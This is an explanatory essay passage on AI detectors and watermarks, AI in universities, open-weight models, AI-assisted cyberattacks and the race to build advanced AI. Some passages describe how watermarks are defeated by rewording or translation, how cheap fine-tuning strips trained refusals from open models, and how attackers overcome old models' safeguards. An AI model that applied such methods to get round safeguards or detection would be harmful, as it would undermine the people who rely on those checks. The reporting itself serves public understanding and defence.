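| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 36 | Usually none | 0.4% |

Even the seemingly tolerable error rate in the middle row would give a student who submits 40 essays over a degree a one-in-three chance of at least one false flag if the errors fell at random. They probably don't, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's writing style will tend to do so again. That would mean fewer students are falsely flagged, but the same ones are flagged repeatedly.

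Staff at Australian Catholic University relied on flags from an AI detector. The university recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, the broadcaster ABC reported. The university dismissed about a quarter of the referrals after investigating. Some students waited months for a decision, with results withheld while they looked for jobs, and had to hand over notes and browsing histories to prove their innocence. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

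Detectors have improved since 2023. In August 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and one free one on nearly 2,000 passages by people and matching passages by four recent models. The commercial detectors did well. The best, Pangram, wrongly flagged no more than about one human passage in 200 and still caught most text that a "humanising" program had disguised. The free one made far too many errors to use in a disciplinary case. However, the passages were reviews, news, fiction and CVs, not essays by students writing in a second language, and newer models have come out since. Some people are also good at detecting AI text. Jenna Russell and colleagues found in 2025 that five people who constantly used chatbots for writing, voting together, misjudged only one of 300 articles, but most lecturers don't have such a group to consult.

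There is also a theoretical case that detection must eventually fail. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues showed in 2023 that a detector's score, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is a coin toss, cannot exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the machine's writing differs from human writing overall. If the distance shrinks to 0.2, no detector can score above 0.68. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that the distance will shrink, and Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues pointed out that small differences add up over a longer text or several texts by the same author. The 2025 results suggest that the distance was still large then.

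### The watermark that OpenAI kept back

A firm can also put a difference into the text on purpose. A statistical watermark does this without adding anything a reader could notice. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a simple version in 2023:

1. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability and draws one at random.
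2. Before each draw, the program uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red". The split changes with every new previous token.
3. It raises the probability of the green tokens a little and then draws.
4. Anyone with the key can later work out which tokens were green and count them.

A person who doesn't know the watermark's key will use green tokens about half the time. In a passage of 400 tokens that means about 200, with a standard deviation of 10 (√(400 × ½ × ½)). If the watermark raises the share to 65%, the count is 260, six standard deviations above chance. A person would reach that by luck about once in a billion passages. A rule that flags passages more than four standard deviations above chance would wrongly flag about one human passage in 30,000, so our class of 200 would see one false accusation in roughly 160 assignments.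 The false-positive rate hardly depends on how a person writes, so learners of English are at no more risk than novelists.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, designed its version of the watermark. The program uses the key to give each candidate token a number *r* between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the highest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the token's probability. Over many keys, each token comes up exactly as often as it would have without the watermark, so the watermark does not lower the quality of the writing. The watermarked text contains more tokens with a high *r* than would be expected by chance.

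Watermarks work poorly on short answers and on text where the next word is nearly forced, such as a list of dates. Editing also weakens them. If a student replaces half the tokens in the 400-token passage, the green count falls to about 230, only three standard deviations above chance, and the passage escapes detection.

In August 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's watermark had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective given enough text. It was therefore ready around the time OpenAI published advice to teachers that answered whether AI detectors work with "In short, no". That advice was about detectors that guess from style, and it was fair at the time, but OpenAI did not tell teachers that it had a better tool.

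OpenAI gave two reasons for holding the watermark back. It had found that the watermark survived light paraphrasing but was easy to defeat by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or having ChatGPT put a special character between words and then deleting it. It also feared stigmatising people who use AI legitimately to write in a second language. Unlike the false alarms at Stanford, the watermark would correctly detect that these people had used AI, but a teacher might still treat legitimate help as cheating. A university could address much of this second problem by changing its rules.

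The newspaper also described an OpenAI survey of ChatGPT users, in which some 69% thought such technology would lead to false accusations and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. In a separate worldwide survey for the company, people favoured a detection tool by four to one. OpenAI's caution is understandable because, like DuPont with CFCs, it would lose customers by acting alone. A rule for the whole industry would prevent most of that loss.

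Suppose that only ChatGPT's text carries a watermark, that 30 of the 40 chatbot users in the class of 200 rely on ChatGPT, and that half of those 30 learn to reword the text or switch to another model. The watermark then catches 15 of the 40. That is a low share, but higher than OpenAI's old detector managed, and the watermark flags almost no innocent students. If students find an unmarked rival as easy to use, the number caught falls towards zero within a term or two, much as Britain's block on a single pirate site mostly sent its users to other sites.

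Google has shown that a large firm can watermark text at scale. In a test of nearly 20 million answers from its chatbot, Gemini, reported in *Nature* in October 2024, users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make generated text detectable by machine as far as is technically feasible. This requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed giving existing systems more time. Neither measure would work for models that anyone can download, because their users can remove a watermark.

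### Whether students learn more or less

Schools would have less reason to worry about chatbots if students learned as much with them as without them. The best-known trial took place in a Turkish high school in 2023, and Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published it in 2025. Nearly a thousand pupils practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave teacher-written hints but not the answers, or with textbooks only. All then sat an exam without help.

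| Group | Marks in practice, against textbooks only | Marks in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with the plain chatbot mostly asked it for answers, and they did not think they had learned less. In 2023, GPT-4 often got the problems wrong. Current models rarely make mistakes at that level, but more accurate answers would not obviously help, since the trouble was that pupils were copying.

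Other trials found gains. Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard (2025) had 194 physics students learn one topic in a well-taught class and another at home with an AI tutor. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The researchers had carefully written the tutor's instructions and worked solutions. They tested students straight afterwards, so the trial did not measure how much of the learning lasted. In Benin City, Nigeria, the World Bank ran a six-week after-school programme in which pupils used a chatbot with a teacher in the room. Their scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil past about 12 others in a group of 100. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from spending more time at school.

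The losses extend beyond teenagers. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment for Anthropic in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar set of tools. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and they were not significantly faster. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code.

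In all these studies, the result depended on who was present and what the program did when a student asked for the answer. The firms control the program, and few schools have staff who could build a tutor like Harvard's.

### Licences for whole universities

In February 2025, California State University (Cal State) bought ChatGPT Edu, a version for educational institutions, for everyone on its campuses. It paid $17 million for 18 months and invited no other bids, according to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). Its chancellor, Mildred García, said that no other system was doing anything like it on that scale. Local News Matters (2026) reports that Cal State renewed in May 2026 for three years at $13 million a year to cover more than 470,000 students and 63,000 staff, which works out to about $24 a person a year.

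Martha Lincoln and Martha Kenney, who teach at San Francisco State University, one of the campuses, spent a year organising against the purchase. In *Paying the Costs of AI Centrism* (Lincoln and Kenney, 2026), they call the renewal costly and counterproductive. Their own campus had proposed laying off 50 to 75 tenured and tenure-track professors, according to an AAUP article. Lincoln told Tech Policy Press that ChatGPT Edu was a version of a free chatbot with no special customisation. The money would not have saved the departments, since the first contract cost about $11 million a year, or 8% of the $144 million cut Cal State faced that year. But the licence fee was only the visible part of the cost. Ryan Jenkins, who chairs the faculty union's AI task force at the San Luis Obispo campus, doubted in Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* that the university had realised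 "how much new work it would require".

The University of California (UC), a separate system, announced its own deal with OpenAI on 19 November 2026. It pays $1.2 million for one year of ChatGPT Edu for all its students and faculty, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). UC has about 300,000 students, so the price is at most $4 per student. Its Davis campus had been paying $144 a year for each staff licence, down from $240, according to UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*. The agreements may allow different amounts of use, but a company that cuts its price this far probably wants something besides the fee, most likely graduates who are used to its product.

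UC said it signed because people across the university already use AI, so they may as well do it on terms that UC has negotiated, with protection for their data. It added that access is uneven, since only some students can pay for better tools. Both points are reasonable, and UC does not require any lecturer to use AI in a course. But making the product free and official for everybody will increase the use that UC gave as a reason for signing.

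Susannah Scott, chair of the Academic Council in UC's faculty senate, wrote that her colleagues disagreed about the merits of the deal but were "united in our concern about the decision-making process". The senate had learned of the decision one hour before the public did. LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that faculty called the deal "unwise".

### Refusal

Supporters of these deals say that graduates will need AI at work. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 66% of business leaders said they would not hire someone without AI skills. Microsoft profits from demand for those skills, but the claim is plausible. Some colleges have acted on it by requiring classes about AI. *‘Question of our time’* (Armesto, 2026) describes one for first-year students at Agnes Scott College in Georgia, and adds that the state's colleges are also looking for ways to protect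 critical thinking.

Opponents argue that calling AI inevitable settles whether to adopt it before universities have asked the question. *The University's Soul Has Been Uploaded* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, urges universities to consider whether AI serves students and staff before rushing to embrace it. The University of California Faculty Association objects to the term "tidal wave" because the term implies that nobody decides whether AI is adopted. It wants the lecturer in charge of each class to choose the technology used there. The two views conflict less than their supporters suggest. A graduate may need to use AI well and also need to have written essays without it as a student, in order to notice when an AI draft is wrong.

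Students have done much of the protesting. On 20 October 2026, the group Irreplaceable organised walkouts across the United States for an "AI freeze". Dozens of students walked out at the State University of New York's Purchase campus (News 12, *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout*, 2026). Students at San Diego State University protested the same day against Cal State's contract with OpenAI (Hyson, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*, 2026). Pupils in Long Beach, California, performed skits and surveyed their classmates to persuade their school district to ban generative AI (Raphael, *Students say AI use is rampant in the classroom*, 2026).

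The petitions of November 2026 were small. *Resisting AI dependency at Trinity College Dublin* (Moghal, 2026), which asks the college to reduce its dependence on AI in teaching, research and daily operations, had 52 signatures by the middle of the month. Another, *Remove and restrict generative AI at Verona Area High School*, comes from pupils annoyed that their school makes posters with AI when it has a graphic design class. They had also heard their teachers say they were encouraged to use AI for grading. The petitions do not show that most students object, and the British figures on use suggest that most don't object enough to stop using AI.

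The more practical demands are for the option to avoid AI. *Students are lobbying for a university-wide ethical AI stance* (Deakin, 2026) describes a motion that students at the University of Warwick in England drafted for a vote in late October. The motion would have their union press the university to guarantee that anyone can finish any course without AI and that no AI grades their work. Students who want to use AI could still do so.

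Stanford students helped bring in the restrictions. *Stanford students demand in-class quizzes to combat AI cheating* (The College Fix, 2026) reports that first-year students in the university's compulsory Civic, Liberal, and Global Education courses will take reading quizzes in class and write essays with pen and paper, after students suggested ways to test what they know. An honest student loses marks relative to classmates who cheat and cannot fix that alone, much as Australian parents found it easier to refuse a child an account when other parents had to refuse as well. *Stanford cements deals with AI tools, sparking criticism* (Schmidt, 2026) reports that the university also gives everyone on campus access to three AI tools, which has annoyed some faculty.

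New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the ban four months later, when the chancellor called the ban a product of "knee-jerk fear". In September 2026, they banned students from using generative AI through eighth grade, or about age 14, News 12 reported. These students can still use chatbots at home, but their teachers may no longer set work that requires one, and firms that want them as customers have to wait or go through their parents.

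## Open-weight AI models and the defenders of computer systems

OpenAI could add a study mode to ChatGPT because ChatGPT runs on its servers. Every request passes through the company, which can refuse it, record it, close the account or change the model for everybody overnight. Some developers give up this control by publishing the model itself, which is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, set by training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and alter it.

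Nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of a language model called LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. Meta's takedown notices removed some copies. Something similar happened in October 2026 to ARTEX, a free program that uses a language model to break into computer systems with little human help. Its developer deleted it after reports that criminals were using it. But altered versions, archived copies and a paid edition stayed in circulation, according to the FBI notice in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026).

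Safeguards don't reliably survive a release either. Some are filters on the developer's servers, which anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out. Others are tendencies to refuse that the developer trained into the weights, and a little more training can remove them. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Adding knowledge that a model never acquired is harder. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that when they filtered material about biological threats out of a model's training text, the model resisted long efforts to teach it that material later. Developers can't easily do the same for hacking, because finding flaws in software takes much the same skills as writing it, and few people would want a model that could not program.

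### Whether to publish

Nobody can recall a published model, but developers choose whether to publish one, and they sometimes wait. In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Before the release that August, the company's researchers trained a private copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It was still less capable than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and added little to what other open models could already do.

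That last comparison is a test of marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already get elsewhere. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for this test in 2024, but found too little research to assess marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. The test is fair to any single developer, but each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of models could each pass while the total danger kept growing.

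Developers have good reasons to publish model weights. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, and that he did not want to depend on a rival's closed system the way Meta had depended on Apple's phones. Researchers can look inside an open model and repeat an experiment on it years later, whereas a company can withdraw a closed one. Users pay only for the computers that run the model. A hospital can run it without sending its records to anyone, and no supplier can raise the price or cut the hospital off. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency weighed these benefits in July 2024 and advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to watch for evidence that would justify restrictions.

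Open-weight models make users only partly independent of developers, because few firms have the computing power to train such models and users rely on those firms for the next version. A more serious objection is that the developer gains users and goodwill from a release, while people who never used the model have to deal with what criminals do with it.

Making a capable model inconvenient to get helps defenders much less than blocking pirate sites helped film studios. Each person who gave up piracy reduced the studios' losses a little, but a few hundred determined users of a capable model can attack thousands of organisations. The claim that determined users will find a way is therefore stronger here than it was for music, at least once a model is public.

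### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) explains that the attackers combined tools meant for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike, said that many attackers used older open models whose safeguards "are easy to overcome". No developer could have prevented those attacks by holding back its newest model.

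The most detailed public figures come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. The Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives preliminary counts of leaks through unauthorised access.

| 2026 | Reports |
|---|---|
| April | 166 |
| May | 163 |
| June | 185 |
| July | 212 |
| August | 235 |
| September | 303 |
| 1–16 October | 830 |

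That is about 52 reports a day in October, against fewer than six in spring. The commission did not record which attackers used AI, and Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says only that many of the breaches are thought to have involved it. The commission notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same incident. One attack on 13 November, on an information service called KARTE, led to leaks at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). So the number of reports probably overstates the number of break-ins, but it is a fair measure of how many organisations had to investigate one and tell their customers. The count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

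In *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), a Reuters article republished by Claims Journal, many of the 16 security, technology and insurance firms surveyed reported 30 to 100% more breaches in October. Guy Segal, who runs the Israeli firm Sygnia, said it turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first six months of the year. One of them, an American company, agreed to pay the ransom, but its attackers replied that they were too busy to deal with it. Security firms have an interest in describing a crisis, which gives weight to the calmer answers. Sophos and Huntress reported no more incidents than a year earlier, and Rapid7 reported more minor break-ins but no increase in severe ones.

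Adapting strains defenders' staff as well as their budgets. Troy Bettencourt, who leads the teams that Palo Alto Networks sends to hacked companies, told Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, that investigations one consultant used to handle now take five to 20 people. Another firm's analysts spent days sorting through hundreds of reported attack programs, many of which did not work. Hurried installation of fixes for flaws that AI had found also appears to have caused some of November's computer outages in the United States, CyberScoop reports.

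Governments were among the victims. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and Canada's government reported AI attacks on its systems (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The bureau recommends that organisations contain intrusions automatically and have a person approve payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Both recommendations put the work on the organisations under attack.

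### The case for adapting

The NCSC officials made a strong argument for putting the cost on defenders. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses they had seen attackers exploit was new, and that ordinary good practice could have prevented "nearly everything". The tools also make a lot of noise on a network, so defenders can spot them, though later versions may be quieter. If the officials are right, the attacked organisations are the cheapest cost avoiders for most of this harm. Installing an existing update costs far less than a breach, and it also protects against attackers who don't use AI.

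That does not settle who should bear the losses when an organisation fails to do it. Japan's 830 reports came from companies, but the leaked data belonged to their customers, who can't install updates on a retailer's server. The NCSC itself blames "tech on the cheap" in *Cyber chief* (2026), meaning British organisations spent too little on their systems for years and left old weaknesses in place. Their suppliers, who sold software with those weaknesses, could also have prevented some of the harm.

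Good practice is also becoming harder to achieve. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning in September from David Chismon of the NCSC that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. On 1 December, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. The NCSC now wants organisations to connect less to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' summary, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A bank may manage that, but a small town council with one technician probably won't.

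The main academic case for adaptation is *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Society can do this by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying the damage. For an attack on a power grid, that might mean deterring the attackers, repairing the grid's software and having a way to restore supply. Bernardi and colleagues propose a repeating cycle of identifying risks, working out responses and carrying them out. They argue that limits on who may build a capable model become harder to enforce as more developers become able to build one, and that such limits also obstruct good uses.

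They offer adaptation as a complement to those limits and address recommendations to governments, industry and outside bodies, but do not say how these groups should divide the cost. Their definition also takes the spread of a capability as given, so it can help a country cope with an open model but cannot establish whether the developer should have published it. A full comparison would count defenders' spending as a cost of the release.

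### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried giving defenders a head start. On 7 April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of putting the model on general sale, it gave access through Project Glasswing to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic expected that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". That is an inevitability claim, and Anthropic stood to gain if people believed its model was powerful. But it used the claim as a reason to delay its own product and to spend more than $100 million on the project, mostly in free use of the model.

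By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the difficulty now lies in checking, disclosing and repairing them. Much of the world's software is open source, and volunteers often maintain it. According to a repost of Anthropic's figures on longform.social, 530 serious flaws had been disclosed to such maintainers, who had fixed 75. Including less serious flaws, they had fixed 97 of 1,596, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. Anthropic's money paid mainly for finding flaws, and the maintainers did most of the repairing.

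The cryptographer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that can still be exploited, but that reason doesn't apply to flaws already repaired.

He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing programs that exploit flaws. Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws, because the partners had also spent far more on looking for them. AISI's tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, likewise found a step up in a field that was already improving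 quickly.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that holding Mythos back achieves little if attackers can already do the same things with another model. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber seemed just as good as Mythos. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A developer can enforce such safeguards only on a closed model.

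### What a delay buys

The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws and how soon attackers get an equally good model elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and AISI estimated four to eight months in its December 2025 trends report. Both figures describe general ability, so the lag could be longer for a skill in which one closed model is far ahead.

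Suppose that a new model reveals 1,000 serious flaws, that attackers need an equally good model to exploit them, and that an open model of that quality appears after six months. Suppose also that the developer's own model has no safeguards, so attackers can use it as soon as it goes on sale, and that defenders repair a fixed share of the remaining flaws each month.

| Developer waits | Flaws left for attackers if defenders repair 10% a month | Flaws left if they repair 30% a month |
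|---|---|---|
| No time | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 months | 810 | 490 |
| 6 months | 531 | 118 |
| 12 months | 531 | 118 |

After six months, waiting longer has no benefit, because attackers can use the open model while honest users still lack the closed one. The table also shows that faster repairs can help more than a longer delay. Defenders who repair 30% a month are better off after two months than those who repair 10% a month are after six.

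Glasswing's early figures are closer to the slow column. Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws in at most six weeks, or roughly 10% a month, and a fix protects nobody until users install it. Paying maintainers might therefore have done more good than waiting another month. The pace has picked up since. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most servers, had more than 1,000 flaws fixed in October alone.

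In the example, releasing the open model at six months is also its developer's decision. If the developer waited two more months, and no rival released one first, the number of remaining flaws would fall from 531 to 430, or from 118 to 58. The developer would give up two months of users and publicity to protect other people's systems. A safeguarded release like Fable 5 can also extend the defenders' lead, as long as the safeguards hold and resellers do not find a way around them.

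A delay by an American developer also achieves less if a foreign one publishes first. CyberScoop names DeepSeek, a Chinese model, among the easily accessible open models that skilled attackers can turn into powerful hacking tools. A government could forbid its contractors and power companies to use foreign models, and it could enforce the rule because it can identify and inspect those organizations. The ban would not stop attackers, who already have copies. More American open models would give businesses an alternative to a Chinese supplier, but they would also give the people behind the autumn's attacks another model to download.

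## The race to build advanced AI: whether a slowdown is possible

An American AI developer who fears that a Chinese rival will publish first has a reason to hurry, and the Chinese developer can reason the same way. People who build frontier models, the most capable of their day, often conclude that nobody can slow the race. The makers of CFCs and social media apps played down their products' harm while arguing against limits. In May 2023, by contrast, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, yet all three companies kept developing AI.

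### Six Senate hearings

Between May 2023 and September 2024, a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee held six hearings on "Oversight of AI". For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach (2026) grouped passages from the 15 hours of testimony into themes. She found that both senators and witnesses repeatedly claimed that AI will bring enormous benefits, is inevitable, and serves American values and interests.

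Her count of the witnesses is inconsistent. In her main text, she counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but her appendix lists 21 people. She labels eight of them (38%) only as "tech industry". Adding three who also worked in academia or ethics research makes 11 (52%), and adding two she labels as formerly in the industry makes 13 (62%). Those two, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and former OpenAI technical staff member William Saunders, came to warn the senators about companies like OpenAI. About half would be a fair figure for industry's share, which is a lot, but less than her word "overwhelmingly" implies.

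Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", an image Senator Cory Booker had used at an earlier hearing. Dally's reasons were that algorithms are public and that anyone can easily send software around the world. These reasons hold for software, as the release of open-weight models has shown. He also argued that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development, but Nvidia sells chips, which are physical goods that customs officers can stop.

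In March 2023, an open letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, signed it. Both testified at the July hearing where Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, brought up the experts who wanted a pause. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said, and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers around.

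Leach takes this as a belief that a pause is impossible, and concludes that neither Blumenthal nor Altman would consider rules to slow AI down or limit its makers' power. That goes too far. Blumenthal was predicting what people would do. Six weeks later, he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed requiring a licence for developers of the most capable models, which Altman had suggested at the first hearing. The proposal did not become law.

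She is more persuasive about a contradiction in the industry's testimony, which described AI as unstoppable and also as so fragile that anything beyond light rules would stall it. The two claims can be reconciled if the first is about the world and the second about the United States, since a country could lose its lead in a technology that spreads everywhere. But if American rules could stall American firms, as the witnesses warned, and those firms are ahead of everyone else, then American rules could slow the most advanced AI for at least as long as the lead lasts.

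The study is one researcher's reading. She reports no second coder, so it is unclear whether another reader would have found the same themes, and she does not count how many statements fit each theme or cut against it. She also set out to look for industry's influence. The study lists one of Dally's remarks under a hearing at which he did not testify, but readers can check the rest because she links to the public transcripts. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that the habit of treating AI's path as largely settled extends beyond industry to people who fear extinction and call for centralised control, accelerationists who reject regulation, and some critical scholars who regard reform as futile.

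### The argument for racing

Put in order, the argument that developers make goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI is possible and so valuable that somebody will build it.
2. If one developer holds back, its rivals will carry on.
3. Holding back therefore prevents nothing, and may make things worse by leaving the technology to people who care less about safety.
4. A careful developer should therefore build it, and society should adjust as it arrives.

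The claim that somebody will build an important technology has good historical support. Rivals' behavior is less certain, because it depends partly on what they expect of each other and what the law allows. The claim that abstaining makes things worse holds only if the abstainer is more careful than its rivals, which every developer tends to believe about itself.

Altman gave the senators the best case for building AI and letting society adjust. He said OpenAI releases its systems as it develops them to give "people and our institutions and you all time to come to grips" with the technology. The alternative he described was to build a very powerful system in secret and then release it all at once. His argument is strong, because the public finds uses and abuses that no laboratory would think of, and finds them while the system is weak and the damage small. Legislators can also try the systems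 they regulate. The Reading researchers could test whether markers notice AI answers, and universities could start changing their exams, only because the chatbot was public. If OpenAI had kept its models private until 2026, schools would have had no preparation for a chatbot that writes far better essays.

Leach calls this a false choice because Altman left out building more slowly or not at all. Leach is right about the omission, but Altman's argument still holds for anyone who thinks the technology is coming regardless, since several small shocks are easier to absorb than one large one. That requires institutions to have time to react to one release before the next. New York City's schools needed more than three years to settle on a rule for younger pupils, and OpenAI replaced its best model several times in that period.

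Releases can also shorten the gaps. Within weeks of ChatGPT's appearance, Google's managers declared a "code red" and moved staff onto competing products. When Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine the following February, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". ChatGPT's release gave teachers and competitors the same early warning, and the competitors moved faster. Practice with small harms also doesn't help much with a harm that nobody can repair, such as the extinction that the 2023 statement warned about.

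### Two games

Economists study this kind of standoff with small tables. Suppose two developers each decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice.

| Developer's choice | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race, no penalty | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with a penalty | 2 | 1 |

Without a penalty, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a developer in this position can sincerely want a slower pace and still race.

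Now suppose that a treaty punishes a developer that races while its rival slows, so that racing alone pays 2. Slowing becomes the better reply to a rival that slows, and racing is still the better reply to one that races. The choice now depends on *p*, the probability that the rival slows:

- Slowing pays 3 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), which is 3*p*.
- Racing pays 2 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*.

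Slowing is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which happens when *p* is more than 50%. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will do what both prefer if it is sure enough that the other will too. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules worked in a similar way, by making it worthwhile to join once enough other countries had.

In this example the penalty disappears if both sides race, as a treaty's sanctions might if the treaty collapsed. If a national law instead took 2 from every developer that raced, racing against another racer would yield −1, and slowing would be the better choice in every case. Washington could impose such a law on OpenAI and Google, but nobody can impose one on the United States and China. The argument that rivals make a slowdown impossible is therefore much stronger when "our rivals" means another country than when it means another firm in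 the same country. Speakers often switch between the two meanings.

A slowdown also depends on catching cheats. If inspectors detect only half of the developers that race in secret, the average reward for racing alone is 3 (half the time 4, half the time 2). That equals the reward for slowing together, so a developer with any doubt that its rival will slow will race. If inspectors detect three-quarters of them, the average reward for racing alone falls to 2.5, and slowing is the better choice only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to slow. More rivals make a slowdown harder. With four rivals, each 80% likely to slow, the chance that all of them do is about 41%.

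Katja Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, objects to the comparison with an arms race. In a conventional arms race, one side can pull ahead and win, but here the winner may be the AI itself. The payoffs in the table can include this risk. Suppose that any race has a one-in-seven chance of ending in a disaster that leaves every developer with a payoff of −10, including one that had slowed down. Racing alone is then worth 6/7 × 4 − 1/7 × 10 = 2, the same as under the penalty. The other payoffs involving a race also fall, and even without a treaty, slowing is better if the rival is more than about 46% likely to slow.

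Two people can disagree about whether a slowdown is possible because they disagree about how likely a disaster is. Someone who thinks a disaster very unlikely sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who puts the chance at one in seven sees it as an assurance game. A developer who expects to run a smaller risk than its rivals has another reason to race, and outsiders have few ways to check whether this expectation is right.

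### Chips and data centres

Rivals may be able to check whether one another have slowed down, because training a frontier model takes more than published mathematics. It takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, running for weeks or months in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Nvidia designs most of those chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print their finest circuits. Computing power is therefore a point of control, much as chemical plants were for CFCs. The American government has used it since October 2022 to restrict what Chinese firms can buy, and has changed the rules several times.

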